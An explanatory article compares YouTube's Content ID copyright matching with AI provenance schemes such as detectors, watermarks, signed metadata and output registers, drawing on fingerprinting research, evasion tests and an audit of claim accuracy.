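# What automated copyright matching shows about enforcing AI provenance against people who try to defeat it

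## What do copyright matching systems and AI provenance schemes do?

Copyright matching is the automatic comparison of uploaded files with a database of protected works. The best-known example is YouTube's Content ID, which has run since 2007 and produced about 2.5 billion claims in 2025, as Arnórsson, Bechtold and colleagues note in *Platform Governance and Automated Enforcement* (2026). A claim is an assertion of rights over an upload. It may block the video, track its audience or redirect its advertising revenue.

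AI provenance schemes instead try to establish where content came from, including whether an AI system made or altered it. The four main methods are AI-content detectors, watermarks, signed metadata and registers of what AI systems have produced. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026), a Microsoft study by Young, Vaughan and colleagues, describes laws that California and the European Union have passed requiring AI companies to mark their output. Some people will try to defeat those marks. There is already a long record of how such a contest goes, because people have spent almost two decades trying to defeat copyright matching or profit from its mistakes.

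### Why YouTube built Content ID

American law did not require automated matching. Under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, a platform had to take down infringing material once the owner complained, but the record companies wanted more. In September 2006, Universal Music head Doug Morris told investors that businesses like YouTube were copyright infringers, according to reports cited in Internet News' *YouTube as Distribution Model?*. That same month, Warner Music Group (2006) announced that YouTube users could put its music in their videos. The deal relied on a promised system for identifying content and reporting royalties. A few weeks later, the Los Angeles Times' *Google, YouTube take fingerprints* (2006) described the change as a move from passive compliance to the proactive approach the labels demanded.

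Viacom, the owner of several television channels and a film studio, sued in March 2007 for $1 billion over almost 160,000 clips. Google, by then YouTube's owner, released a test version of Content ID that October under the name Video Identification. ABC News' *Google Testing YouTube Antipiracy System* quoted a product manager who said it went "above and beyond our legal responsibilities", and a law professor who agreed that the statute did not require such a system. Content ID therefore began as a compromise between a platform and a small number of large, organised copyright owners, and its design still reflects what those owners wanted.

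### One upload, step by step

Suppose a record label owns a recording, and a YouTube user uploads a holiday video with forty seconds of it on the soundtrack.

The label has already delivered a reference file, a copy of the recording that YouTube compares uploads with, along with a description. For a sound recording, YouTube's *Content eligible for Content ID* requires the description to include at least the title, artist and record label. The label also lists the countries where it owns the rights. YouTube uses the reference file to compute a fingerprint, a compact description of the sound that software can use to recognise copies. Computing the fingerprint adds nothing to the recording. YouTube's *What is a reference?*, a help page for rights holders, recommends full-length files over clips because they produce more matches.

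When the holiday video arrives, Content ID compares it with the fingerprints on file. According to Arnórsson and colleagues, the software looks for the recording first and, if it finds no match, compares the melody, which can catch a cover version. YouTube lets rights holders such as the label make a claim depend on how much of the upload matches, how much of the reference file it matches, and whether the match is in the sound, the picture or both. They can also queue doubtful cases for human review.

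Forty seconds is enough for this label, so Content ID claims the video and applies the choice the label made in advance. YouTube's *How Content ID works* lists three choices: block the video, track its viewing figures, or monetise it with advertisements, sometimes sharing the revenue with the uploader. The choice can differ by country, so a video can earn money for the label in one and be blocked in another. According to YouTube's operations guide, all this happens before publication, although in 2007 Google insisted that it would never hold uploads back to check them. Content ID also runs what YouTube calls a legacy scan of videos uploaded before the reference file existed, starting with recent and popular ones.

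The holiday video will probably stay up and carry advertisements. Rights holders chose to monetise over 90% of claims in the second half of 2023, according to YouTube's transparency report. The uploader gets an email and can accept the claim, cut or replace the song, or dispute the claim. YouTube's *Learn about copyright claims* states that the company does not mediate these disputes. It also distinguishes a claim, which usually affects only the one video, from a copyright strike, which follows a valid legal removal request and counts against the whole channel.

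The software detects only a resemblance. YouTube relies on the rights holder to say who owns the recording, where they own it, and whether the copyright is still in force. Arnórsson and colleagues point out that it does not even require an expiry date. They therefore measure two things separately. Matching accuracy is how often a claim names the work that is in the upload. Enforcement accuracy is how often uploads are claimed when they should be and left alone otherwise. A claim that correctly identifies a melody whose copyright expired years ago is a matching success but an enforcement failure.

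YouTube gives few rights holders access to its matching system because the system relies heavily on what they declare. Applicants must own exclusive rights to a substantial body of material that users frequently upload. In late 2023, a little over 7,700 partners had access. Other rights holders use weaker tools, such as a web form for requesting removals, or pay a company to manage their rights.

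### Four ways to establish provenance

*Reducing Risks Posed by Synthetic Content* (2024), from the US standards agency NIST, divides the techniques by when the work takes place. Provenance tracking records the origin and history of content, while detection examines content for such a record or for other signs of AI. For each scheme, the practical question is what someone must do when the content is made and what someone else must have to check it.

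An AI-content detector is a classifier that infers from a file's content alone whether an AI system made it, so nothing has to be done when the content is generated. In *SoK*, a survey of watermarking, Zhao, Gunn and colleagues (2024) distinguish detectors trained on examples of human and AI work from detectors that look for statistical signatures without such training. Both kinds work without the help of any AI company, which is a large advantage. But the traces they rely on are accidental and fade as generators improve. OpenAI withdrew its own detector of AI-written text because it was too inaccurate. Most detectors also can't identify which model made the content.

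An AI company adds a watermark as its model generates output, using a key to plant a hidden signal. Google's SynthID, for example, shifts the probabilities with which a language model picks its next word, and makes small changes to the spectrogram of a piece of audio or the pixels of an image. Checking for the watermark requires the matching detector and, in most designs, a key. Some watermarks can only be detected as present or absent, while others also hold a short message such as the model's version. The technique requires the model to have some freedom in what it produces, because if a prompt allows exactly one answer, adding a signal would change the answer. Making the detector public lets anybody check a file, but it also lets an attacker test each attempt to remove the watermark.

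Signed metadata keeps the provenance record alongside the content. The leading standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). A camera, editing program or AI service attaches a manifest recording how the file was made and edited. The manifest includes a cryptographic hash of the content, a number that changes if even one pixel does, and the tool signs the whole manifest with a private key. Checking it requires no secret, only the attached manifest, a list of trusted signers, and software that verifies the signature and recomputes the hash. A valid manifest shows that a particular signer made certain statements about this exact file, and those statements deserve as much trust as the signer does. Young and colleagues stress that a valid manifest does not prove the content true.

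An output register is the provenance scheme most like Content ID. The AI company fingerprints everything its system generates and stores the fingerprints, and the checker fingerprints a suspect file and looks for a near match. The checker therefore needs access to the register of every company whose system might have made the file. Adobe already does something like this with its image generator Firefly. Collomosse and Parsons (2024), in *To Authenticity, and Beyond!*, report that Adobe fingerprints many millions of generated images a day so that an image that has lost its signed metadata can be reunited with it. Zhao and colleagues see three obstacles to recording all output: it requires storage and coordination between companies, it exposes private exchanges with AI systems, and it misses the output of models that anyone can download and run without a company keeping records. NIST mentions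 the idea in a footnote and says that nobody has studied it much.

### A known work against an unknown source

Copyright matching software checks whether an upload resembles a known work, using an original that the owner has supplied. Most provenance schemes try to determine whether a new work came from any of many possible sources, and they have no original to compare it with. A song newly composed by an AI system, for example, may not resemble any particular existing work. The output register is the exception because it saves each output as an original for later comparison.

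Someone evading an AI provenance scheme has more freedom to change the song than someone evading copyright matching. A person who uploads a hit song without permission wants people to hear that song, so any disguise must leave it recognisable, which usually leaves something for the fingerprint to match. A person who passes off an AI song as their own needs only a song that people like, so they can rework it heavily, or discard it and generate another with a system that adds no mark.

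Copyright matching and provenance schemes also differ in who supplies the information. ABC News observed in 2007 that the matching system would depend on owners' willingness to submit their works. Owners had good reason to do so, since they were losing money. A provenance mark has to come from the company whose system made the content or, if the model is downloadable, from the person running it, who may want to hide where the content came from. Coverage, the share of relevant works or AI systems that a scheme includes, is therefore harder to build for provenance than for copyright.

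A negative result also means something different for AI provenance than for copyright matching. If Content ID finds no match, the owner of an unregistered work loses a claim, but no one concludes that the video is free of copyright. If a checker finds no AI mark, people may well conclude that a human made the file, though it could just as easily have come from an AI system that adds no marks or have lost its mark. Collomosse and Parsons similarly note that a fingerprint alone cannot show whether an image ever had metadata.

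Finally, the provenance question does not always have a clear answer. A photograph in which an AI tool has filled in a patch of sky is partly captured and partly generated, and Young and colleagues expect most media to become mixtures like this. A copyright match can also be partial, but the software can measure it in seconds of sound.

The table sets the parts of Content ID beside their nearest counterparts.

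| Part of Content ID | AI-content detector | Watermark | Signed metadata | Output register |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference file | None; developers may train on sample works | None; the checker uses a key | None; the record travels with the file | Each output, or just its fingerprint |
| Fingerprint | Statistical traces in the content | Hidden signal added at generation | Cryptographic hash in the manifest | Fingerprint, as in Content ID |
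| Match | Score above a threshold | Detector finds the signal | Signature, signer and hash all pass | Close resemblance to a stored output |
| Ownership details | None | Sometimes a model or user identifier | Signed statements about origin and edits | The company's entry for that output |
| Approved rights holders | None | AI companies that hold keys | Signers on a trust list | AI companies that keep a register |
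| Preset choice to block, track or monetise | None | None | None | None |

The bottom row is empty because these techniques only produce information. Someone, usually the platform, must then decide whether to label an AI-made song, take away its earnings or leave it as it is.

### Adversaries and careless users

An evading uploader knows what is in the file and alters it to avoid detection. On YouTube, they might change the speed of a song. To defeat a provenance scheme, they delete the manifest, remove the watermark, or reword a text until the detector's score drops.

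A lying claimant can corrupt the records without altering the content. They might give YouTube a reference file of someone else's music, wait for matches, and collect the advertising money. YouTube threatens legal liability and expulsion for improper claims. Provenance schemes are vulnerable in a similar way wherever they accept entries on trust. If someone managed to add an illustrator's drawings to a register of AI outputs, her own work would afterwards be identified as machine-made.

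The forger makes human work look AI-generated, or AI-generated work look human. Young and colleagues call these reversal attacks and give an example of each. In one, the attacker uses an AI tool to make a trivial edit to a real photograph. The tool truthfully records that AI modified the image, and a crude checker then reports the photograph as AI-generated. In the other, the attacker strips the manifest and watermark from an AI image, takes a screen capture, and uses a stolen certificate to sign the capture with a statement that a camera took it. The first attack is awkward for any scheme that reduces its findings to a single label, because the forgery contains no false statement.

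Careless users can defeat these systems without meaning to, by cropping, taking screenshots, or posting to sites that discard metadata, as every social media site routinely did when Collomosse and Parsons wrote in 2024. Rights holders can be careless too. YouTube's *Qualify for Content ID* reminds applicants that compilations, remixes and video game footage often include material that is not exclusively theirs. A reference file made from such material will match innocent people's uploads.

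Careless and deliberate damage can look the same, but an adversary whose first attempt fails will try something else. A scheme that survives ordinary resizing and compression has therefore been shown to withstand careless handling, which says little about whether it can withstand an adversary. Zhao and colleagues expect that most users will never try to remove a watermark, so even a weak one helps where people have nothing to lose from detection, such as in keeping AI images out of training data. But Young and colleagues expect attackers with the resources of a state to defeat signed metadata, watermarks and fingerprints.

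### Counting errors

A false positive means flagging something that should not be flagged. A false negative means missing something that should be. Suppose an AI system made 100 of 1,000 songs and people made the other 900. A detector flags 90 of the AI songs and misses 10, a false negative rate of 10%. It also flags 18 of the 900 human songs, a false positive rate of 2%.

Although the detector wrongly flags only 2 per cent of human songs, 18 of the 108 songs it flags are by people, or one in six. That proportion rises when AI songs are rarer. If only 10 of the 1,000 songs were AI-made and the error rates stayed the same, the detector would flag 9 AI songs and about 20 human ones, so more than two thirds of the flagged songs would be by people.

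A trained detector's stated false positive rate is an average over the samples its developers tried, and the rate can be much worse for music or writing unlike those samples. Zhao and colleagues set a stricter standard for watermarks. A detector has a false positive rate of at most ε if, for any fixed piece of content *x*, the probability of flagging *x* is at most ε over the random choice of the detection key. This bound has to hold for every individual item, so it protects an author with an unusual style as well as a typical one.

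False negative and false positive rates do not measure how well a watermark withstands an adversary. Zhao and colleagues define the false negative rate on watermarked content that nobody has modified, and use a separate term, robustness, for detection after someone has altered it. The false positive rate concerns content made without any knowledge of the keys or any attempt to imitate the mark, so a watermark can have an excellent false positive rate and still be easy to forge. Resistance to forgery is a separate property called unforgeability, which means that an attacker without the generation key cannot feasibly produce content that passes as the model's own unless the model output it.

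## How does audio matching work, and why can changes of pitch and speed defeat it?

The music in a home video is rarely an exact copy of the label's reference file, because the phone has compressed the sound and somebody may be talking over it. A useful fingerprint has to keep only the features of the sound that survive such damage. The best-known published method can identify a song playing in a noisy pub, but a small change of speed can defeat it.

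### From recording to fingerprint

The method comes from Shazam, the company whose phone service names the song playing in a room. *An Industrial-Strength Audio Search Algorithm* (Wang, 2003) describes how it works. The software turns a recording into a spectrogram, a chart with time along one axis, frequency along the other, and the strength of the sound at each point. It keeps only the local peaks, the points with more energy than everything around them, and records their time and frequency but not their strength. The result is a scatter of dots, which Wang compares to a star field. Background chatter adds false dots and hides some real ones, but a strong peak in the music usually stays where it was.

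A single peak is poor evidence of which song is playing, since many songs have a peak at 1,000 Hz. The software therefore pairs each peak, called an anchor, with several others nearby. It turns each pair into a hash, a single number that combines the two frequencies and the time between them. If each of those three measurements can take about a thousand values, a hash can take about a billion. Wang estimated that pairing made searches roughly 10,000 times faster but required ten times the storage. With each hash, the database stores which song it came from and when the anchor occurs in that song.

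To identify an upload, the software computes its hashes in the same way and looks up exact matches. Many songs will share a few hashes with it by chance, so the software also compares when the matching hashes occur. Suppose the holiday video uses the label's song from its one-minute mark. A hash 2 seconds into the video's music matches one 62 seconds into the reference file, and a hash at 10 seconds matches one at 70. The difference is 60 seconds in both cases. The software scores each song by counting the matches that share the same difference, so a wrong song scores low because its differences vary.

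The operator still has to decide how high a score must be to count as a match. Wang looked at the scores of wrong songs, then set a threshold that wrong songs would pass only as often as the operator could accept, such as one time in 1,000 or 10,000.

According to Wang, a badly damaged 15-second sample can still produce a match when only 1 or 2% of its hashes contribute. In tests against 10,000 songs, the software recognised half of the 15-second samples even when noise from a real pub was about eight times as powerful as the music.

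Redundancy explains much of this. If each peak survives with probability *p*, a pair survives with probability of about *p*², or 0.25 when *p* is 0.5. But if the software makes ten pairs from each anchor, the chance that the anchor and at least one of its partners survive is *p* × [1 − (1 − *p*)¹⁰]. When *p* is 0.5, that is 0.4995, almost the same as for a single peak. The calculation assumes that damage affects each peak independently, so it doesn't apply to a change of speed, which moves every peak at once.

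### What a 5% speed-up does to a hash

The software sorts frequencies into narrow bins. If it cuts CD-quality sound into windows of 4,096 samples, for example, each bin is about 10.8 Hz wide. Playing the song 5% faster moves a peak from 1,000 Hz to 1,050 Hz, nearly five bins away. The lookup requires an exact match, so a hash made from the shifted peak won't match the original song's.

Editing software can also change either the tempo or the pitch alone. The table shows how each kind of edit affects one pair of peaks.

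| Version | Lower peak | Higher peak | Time between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1,000 Hz | 2,000 Hz | 1.00 s |
| 5% faster, pitch rises too | 1,050 Hz | 2,100 Hz | 0.95 s |
| 5% faster, same pitch | 1,000 Hz | 2,000 Hz | 0.95 s |
| 5% higher, same tempo | 1,050 Hz | 2,100 Hz | 1.00 s |

Some hashes will survive a small change by luck. A peak at 100 Hz, for instance, moves only 5 Hz and may stay in its bin. But if the tempo has changed, the time difference between the video and the reference file varies from match to match, so the surviving matches no longer cluster at one value. In a video that plays the song 5% faster, the moment at 2 seconds corresponds to 62.1 seconds in the reference file, and the moment at 40 seconds corresponds to 102 seconds. The difference grows from 60.1 to 62 seconds.

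Listeners can still recognise a tune when its pitch changes, because they rely largely on the distances between its notes. The two notes in the table, for example, are an octave apart in every row. A 5% rise in pitch is a little less than a semitone, the step between neighbouring piano keys. An evader can therefore change what the fingerprint measures and still leave the music much as the audience wants it.

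### How much of this applies to Content ID

Content ID's method is only partly public. *Do You See What I See?* (2022), a review of automated content analysis, traces the system to a licence that YouTube took in 2006 from Audible Magic, a company that sells audio matching. Audible Magic's patents suggest that it computes fingerprints from segments of a spectrogram. Audible Magic's *Zones of Distinguishability* says that its standard fingerprint summarises the sound with coefficients called MFCCs, whereas Shazam uses peaks. It also says that this fingerprint tolerates shifts in pitch or tempo of a few per cent. Google later patented other techniques, but a patent does not show whether the company uses the invention. The worked example explains a weakness that many fingerprints share, but not the point at which Content ID fails. To find that point, somebody had to upload altered songs and check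 whether Content ID still matched them.

Scott Smitelli tested Content ID in April 2009 by uploading 82 videos containing altered versions of "I Know What Boys Like" by the Waitresses. The digital rights group EFF quoted his conclusions at length. Content ID caught every change of volume, including one version too quiet to hear and another so distorted that it was unbearable. It also caught the song under constant background noise until the noise passed what he called the 45% mark. Small changes of pitch or tempo didn't hide the song either, and he had to alter one of them by about 5% before the system consistently missed it.

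That pattern fits the peak method, since volume and noise leave the peaks in place while changes of pitch and tempo move them. More strangely, Content ID recognised the song when he re-recorded it with a camcorder from 5 feet and from 31 feet, but not from 12. It also missed the song when he silenced the first 30 seconds, yet caught it when he kept only those 30 seconds. He inferred that the database held only the opening of the song. If he was right, Content ID missed the song because the reference was incomplete, and a better matching method would not have helped.

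These tests covered one song, on a system that has had seventeen years to change. Only a year and a half after them, Smitelli warned in *YouTube vs. Fair Use* that some of his findings might be out of date. He also wrote that a YouTube employee had told him that Audible Magic's system did the audio matching and that Google had built the video matching itself. The employee knew that people could get past the video matching by flipping the picture left to right. YouTube had left this gap open, despite complaints from rights holders, partly because "nobody wanted to watch a video that had been flipped".

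YouTube was relying on the changes that hid a copy from matching to also make it worse to watch or hear. That is a reasonable assumption for a famous film, but not for a new AI-made song, because listeners have no familiar original to compare it with.

### Fingerprints that tolerate pitch and speed changes

Postelnicu, Sharifi and Bernstein (2015) explain in *System and method for adding pitch shift resistance to an audio fingerprint* that a fingerprint designed to pick out one exact recording can miss the same recording at another pitch. This can happen even when nobody is trying to evade matching, because somebody may speed up a soundtrack to fit a time slot, and ordinary audio compression can shift the pitch slightly. Storing a separate fingerprint for each likely pitch would strain a database of millions or billions of recordings. The inventors' solution, for which Google applied for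 a patent in December 2012, is to compute fingerprints of the song at several pitches, such as the original, a higher one and a lower one, and fill each position in a combined fingerprint with the value from one of them. The combined fingerprint takes up no more space than an ordinary one, and an upload at any of the chosen pitches should match part of it.

Another remedy is to store the relative positions of peaks. Sonnleitner and Widmer, in *Robust Quad-Based Audio Fingerprinting*, borrowed the idea from astronomy, where software can identify stars in a photograph without knowing its scale. They describe peaks in groups of four. Speeding up the song squeezes each group together but leaves the relative positions of its peaks unchanged. The method works much better on longer excerpts. Cortès-Sebastià, Martin and colleagues (2025), in *PeakNetFP*, cite tests in which tempo ranged from 70%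 to 130% of the original. Average accuracy was 92.9% for 10-second excerpts but only 28.1% for 2.5-second excerpts. Their own system, a small neural network that takes spectrogram peaks as its input, ranked the right song first more than 90% of the time at tempos from half to double the original.

In *Robust Neural Audio Fingerprinting using Music Foundation Models*, Singh, Bhat and colleagues (2025) changed tempo and pitch together, which makes matching harder. They took 10-second excerpts, altered the tempo by up to half and the pitch by up to five semitones, and searched for the originals among 5,000 tracks. An open-source program modelled on Shazam found 12% of them, while the researchers' best neural network found 87%. But they had trained the network on the same kinds of distortion that they used in the test, so its score is weak evidence of how it would handle an edit that nobody anticipated.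 The network found only 63% of excerpts after a filter removed the highest and lowest frequencies, even though it had trained on that kind of edit.

Many freely available matching tools still cope poorly with changes of pitch and speed. *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance* (Kazempourradi, Mojtahedi and Mohseni, 2026), a study done for a provenance company, tested publicly available fingerprints, not Content ID. When pitch was raised by two semitones, the popular fingerprint Chromaprint ranked the right recording first only 1% of the time, compared with 7% for a program based on spectrogram peaks and 6% for a neural fingerprint. An audio watermark in the same study also failed under pitch and speed changes. Such changes can also mislead detectors of AI-generated music.

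One system in that comparison, CLAP, still found the right recording 91% of the time after the change of pitch. It describes the general sound of a piece of music, which is not closely tied to one recording. But background noise made it much less accurate, and different recordings can have a similar general sound. With thresholds set to limit false matches to about 1% of searches, CLAP detected 39% of all altered excerpts and Chromaprint detected 70%. A platform that used a looser description to catch pitch changes would have to accept more false matches or miss some true ones.

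The two studies got different results for pitch. When only the pitch had changed, the program that Singh and colleagues modelled on Shazam identified 91% of excerpts, while the peak-based program that Kazempourradi and colleagues tested identified 7%. The lower figure is easier to believe, given how the hashes work. Exact success rates from any one laboratory therefore deserve some caution, but both studies found that ordinary fingerprints work poorly when the tempo changes.

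Researchers have also begun testing against larger changes in speed. *Applicability and Generalization of Audio Fingerprinting Methods to Speech* (2026) reports that older evaluations sped up or slowed down audio by 2% to 6%, while newer ones go as far as 50%. Commercial suppliers have moved in the same direction. Audible Magic now sells a separate service, Broad Spectrum, for music altered too heavily for its standard fingerprint. The company advertises that the service can handle changes well beyond those it finds in practice.

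### How common altered music is, and who alters it

The best recent figures come from companies that sell ways of finding altered music and so benefit from reporting large numbers. Audible Magic's *Speeding up…* (2024) estimates that as much as 50% of the music on platforms for user uploads has a different pitch or tempo from the original. Most of the changes are small, but the company reports a significant number of 20% or more. *The state of modified audio*, from its competitor Pex, reports that 38.03% of the songs Pex found on TikTok in 2023 were altered, up from 24.55% the year before.

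These totals depend on what counts as altered. In a later tally of chart songs, Pex's *Modified audio spotlight* counted a recording as altered if its speed differed by at least 1% or its pitch by at least a quarter of a semitone. If Pex used the same cut-off for TikTok, its 38% includes songs that would sound normal to many listeners.

Most people who speed up a song probably do it because they like the result. Fans share sped-up versions in a style called nightcore, and Pex notes that record labels have released such versions of their own songs. Other people may do it for money. In *More than 1M modified audio tracks are on DSPs*, written for Pex, Mills (2023) counts over a million altered tracks on streaming services and argues that they divert revenue from rights holders.

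These figures don't separate evaders from fans. Software can measure that a song runs 8% fast, but not why someone sped it up. A platform that treated every sped-up song as attempted evasion would mostly accuse fans, and evaders benefit from being hard to distinguish from those fans. Searching titles helps little, because fewer than 1% of the uploads that Pex identified had titles with words marking them as altered.

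An altered upload can stay online even if the alteration failed to prevent a match. People who post television episodes often speed them up, lower the voices or flip the picture. Lifehacker reports that the critic Mike Rugnetta considers these tricks just superstition. The owner may have recognised the episode and chosen to take the advertising revenue, as rights holders do with most claims on YouTube. The uploader may then believe that the changes kept the episode online.

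### A disturbance designed to defeat the matcher

Speeding up a song is a crude way to disguise it, and someone can try it without knowing how matching works. Saadatpanah, Shafahi and Goldstein (2019), in *Adversarial Attacks on Copyright Detection Systems*, calculated changes to the audio that would disrupt a song's fingerprint while leaving the song recognisable. They tested original and altered 30-second excerpts from two hits, Stevie Wonder's "Signed, Sealed, Delivered" and Kesha's "Tik Tok", on the music recognition service AudioTag and on Content ID. Both systems identified the original excerpts and missed the altered ones.

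YouTube's Content ID was harder to fool than AudioTag. On a scale from 0 to 1, the largest change to any point in the sound wave was 0.03 for AudioTag and 0.10 for Content ID. Listeners would hardly notice the first disturbance but would easily notice the second, although they would still recognize the song at once. Careful design let these disturbances work at lower strength than random noise, which had to be about four times as strong to defeat AudioTag and three times as strong to defeat Content ID.

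Two songs are too few to establish a success rate, and YouTube may have strengthened its system since 2019. The more lasting finding is that disturbances designed against the researchers' own simple imitation of Shazam's method also worked on both systems, even though the researchers did not know how either one worked. Keeping a matching method secret therefore offers less protection than it might seem to. The researchers said they were not experts in audio and expected specialists to do better.

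They also argued that copyright matching is unusually exposed to this kind of attack, partly because the uploader supplies the digital file directly. Someone who alters a road sign to fool a car's camera has to make the trick work in different light and from different angles, but an altered song reaches the platform exactly as the evader saved it. Shazam's designers prepared for noisy pubs and poor phone lines, whereas YouTube may receive a file in which someone has deliberately chosen every detail. AI provenance schemes face the same problem whenever they check uploaded files.

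The threshold also has to be strict because, as Saadatpanah and colleagues point out, most uploads should match nothing. A phone app that guesses the wrong song does little harm, but a wrong match on YouTube may block an innocent person's video. The risk grows with the size of the database. Kazempourradi and colleagues give the expected number of false matches per search as *N* × *p*, where *N* is the number of works in the database and *p* is the average chance of a false match with any one of them. With ten million works and a *p* of one in ten million, each innocent upload would produce one false match on average. Reducing that to one false match per hundred uploads requires a *p* of one in a billion. The platform can lower *p* by requiring a closer resemblance, but then an evader can escape with smaller changes.

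Matching is also difficult because many different works closely resemble one another. Saadatpanah and colleagues argue that this makes matching systems easier to fool, as it does image recognition software that must distinguish many similar kinds of animal, but they did not test the argument on music. The 2026 benchmark offers some support. Its music collection contained a few recordings under two different identifiers, and Kazempourradi and colleagues found that Chromaprint detected only 36% of altered excerpts when they treated the duplicates as separate works, but 70% after they corrected for them. When near-identical recordings count as false matches, the threshold has to be so strict that it also excludes many true matches.

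### Old uploads and better matching

An evader has to choose a disguise before uploading and can't improve it later without deleting the video and uploading a new version. The platform keeps the file and can check it again with better software, so an upload that evades a match today may still be caught later. A song sped up by 6% may have escaped Content ID in 2009, but the newer fingerprints described above would probably recognise it.

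It is not public how much YouTube uses this advantage. YouTube can search its archive, since Smitelli found in 2009 that it was already scanning videos older than Content ID. The legacy scan checks older videos against a new reference file, but YouTube's *What is a claim?* does not mention checking them again when the matching method improves.

Old videos can become open to copyright claims without any change in the matching technology. In 2026 the video app Relive warned users that, after 1 September, YouTube might automatically place claims on older videos with music Relive had previously licensed through the company Melodie.

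Rescanning is a limited deterrent. It takes computing time, which may be why YouTube's legacy scan begins with recent and popular videos. A match may also come after most of the audience has watched the video, when blocking it achieves little. The risk of a match three years later hardly matters to someone who posts a sped-up hit to catch a brief trend, though it matters more to someone building a lasting catalogue of disguised recordings.

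A platform could rescan old uploads for AI-made songs in the same way, using a better detector. A better watermark would not help it find those songs, because a watermark has to be in the file from the start.

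## How often are copyright matches and claims right?

Besides missing disguised music, Content ID misses some music that nobody has altered and claims some that anyone is free to use. YouTube publishes how many claims rights holders make and how many of them uploaders dispute, but not how many are correct, so for years outsiders had to rely largely on anecdotes. In 2018, for example, TorrentFreak's *YouTube’s Content-ID Flags Music Prof’s Public Domain Beethoven and Wagner Uploads (Updated)* described a music professor named Kaiser who posted a video with out-of-copyright music in the background and received a claim in less than three minutes. He then opened a test account, posted more copyright-free music, and received more claims.

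### An audit with known answers

Arnórsson and colleagues ran this kind of test on a large scale, uploading 15,740 videos with a blank screen and music whose legal status they had determined separately. They recorded which videos Content ID claimed, for whom, and in which countries. Their results come from a preliminary conference draft dated July 2026, so details may change. *Out of Tune?*, a 2025 public abstract by Bechtold, Arnórsson and Peukert, had already reported that both main error rates were 45%.

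The researchers kept every video private, so no rights holder could find one and claim it by hand. They also read the data YouTube's servers sent to their account page, which showed when Content ID had finished checking a video. If a video had no claim after that, they knew Content ID had checked it and let it pass.

The main results came from two sets of uploads. One contained 30-second previews of 4,000 commercial recordings that were still in copyright. The researchers drew the recordings from a list of about 907,000 Spotify tracks in more than 6,000 genres. A system that enforced every copyright would have claimed all 4,000 uploads.

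The other set contained 790 recordings of classical music written between 1521 and 1921. The compositions were out of copyright, and the recordings carried Creative Commons licences, which let anyone reuse them. Almost half came from the Isabella Stewart Gardner Museum, which gives away recordings of its concerts. Some of the recordings may still be in copyright, but YouTube allows claims only on material that the claimant controls exclusively, so the claims on these videos broke its rules.

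The researchers did not disguise the music in either set. They also set aside fair use, the American rule that permits some copying for purposes such as criticism. Their main results therefore show how Content ID treats ordinary copies of music, but not how it handles disguised copies or fair use.

### The right song, but not always the right recording

Content ID claimed 2,186 of the commercial recordings, and 97.9% of those claims named the right work. The researchers compared the title and artist in each claim with Spotify's details, which confirmed 1,989 of them. They checked the other 197 with an AI model that could search the web, which accepted 152 as the same song and rejected 45.

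The model checked only whether the claim named the same song, so it could accept a cover version or another recording. If all 152 of those claims named the wrong recording, the share of claims naming the right one would fall to 91%. The researchers also saw only the label on each reference file and did not hear the file. A correct match to a mislabelled file would look like a mistake, so the true share of correct matches may be somewhat higher than 97.9%.

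Content ID's accuracy on the classical videos depends on whether the right work means the composition or the recording. It made 417 claims on these videos, identifying the correct composition in 92.6% of them and the correct recording in none. For example, it might match a 1960s performance of a Bach suite to a 2010 recording by somebody else.

Arnórsson and colleagues conclude that the matching technology performs well and that most wrong claims have other causes, such as bad ownership data. That conclusion is convincing for pop songs but less so for the classical videos, because 295 of the 417 claims asserted rights in a recording other than the one in the video. Two pianists playing the same sonata produce many of the same notes in the same order, so a fingerprint that tolerates noise and compression may not distinguish their recordings. The researchers could not rule out another explanation,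 that the reference files contained the museum's own recordings under other performers' names.

An AI provenance scheme would face a similar difficulty if it had to tell an AI-made performance of a sonata from a pianist's, because recognising the sonata would not show which it was.

### Why so much protected music went unclaimed

Matching accuracy covers only the claims that Content ID makes, but enforcement accuracy also depends on the videos it doesn't claim. Its results on those videos were much worse.

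| Music in the video | Videos | Claimed | Not claimed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial recordings in copyright | 4,000 | 2,186 (54.6%) | 1,814 (45.4%) |
| Classical recordings free to reuse | 790 | 359 (45.4%) | 431 (54.6%) |

Both error rates are 45.4% by coincidence. The first row's errors are missing claims, and the second row's are claims that should not exist.

In each of the 1,814 misses, the recording was unaltered and filled the video's whole soundtrack. YouTube says Content ID sometimes fails to find a match because the uploader tried to evade it or the video used the work only fleetingly, but neither reason explains these misses.

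The researchers estimated how much of the gap poor matching could explain. They took the share of videos that Content ID claimed (0.5465), multiplied it by the share of claims that named the right work (0.979), and divided by α, the chance that the software recognises a recording when it has a usable reference file. The audit could not measure α. The researchers instead borrowed a range of 0.90 to 0.997 from tests that Google engineers published in 2007 on a similar system. The lower value gives

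0.979 × 0.5465 ÷ 0.90 ≈ 0.595.

Even if the software failed to recognise one recording in ten, about 40% of those it could recognise would still have received no correct claim.

A figure from 2007 is weak evidence about a system in 2023, and the audit itself offers a better check. Content ID claimed about 90% of recordings from the three major labels (Universal, Sony and Warner) at average popularity, against about 58% of independent recordings. Both groups' uploads were of the same kind and went through the same software. If the matching caused most of the misses, Content ID should have often missed the major labels' recordings too.

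Those two percentages come from a statistical model that adjusts for a track's popularity and the country where its owner registered it. Without those adjustments, the independent figure is closer to 51%. Going from the least to the most popular track raised the chance of a claim by 67 percentage points for independent recordings, but by only about 25 for major-label recordings. The major labels appear to register nearly everything, while independent labels' registrations are patchy, especially for obscure songs.

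Coverage, then, explains most of the missing claims. Content ID cannot match a recording to a reference file that nobody has supplied.

Only about 8% of the tracks in the sample came from major labels, so the 45.4% figure mostly describes independent music. Obscure tracks also count as much as hits in that figure. In British streaming data that Arnórsson and colleagues cite, the top 1% of tracks receive 75% to 80% of plays. If the music people borrow for their videos is roughly as concentrated, Content ID probably misses a smaller share of the undisguised copies that people actually upload.

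Some of those misses may also be what the owner wanted. A musician may be happy for fans to use a song, or may never have heard of Content ID. Others want to take part but do not qualify for direct access, so they have to go through a distributor. DistroKid charges $4.95 a year for each single and keeps 20% of the advertising revenue it collects, while CD Baby charges no separate fee but keeps 30%. Staying out is sensible for a song that earns a few dollars a year. A rights holder may also have told YouTube to ignore short matches, in which case a 30-second preview would not have produced a claim.

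The researchers count a missing claim as an enforcement failure when the owner wanted to take part but YouTube's rules or a distributor's prices prevented it. They don't know how many of the 1,814 misses fit that description, because they could see whether a claim appeared but not what the owner wanted. Some owners do feel shut out. One complaint in a 2020 review by the US Copyright Office was that under YouTube's policy "the little guy need not apply".

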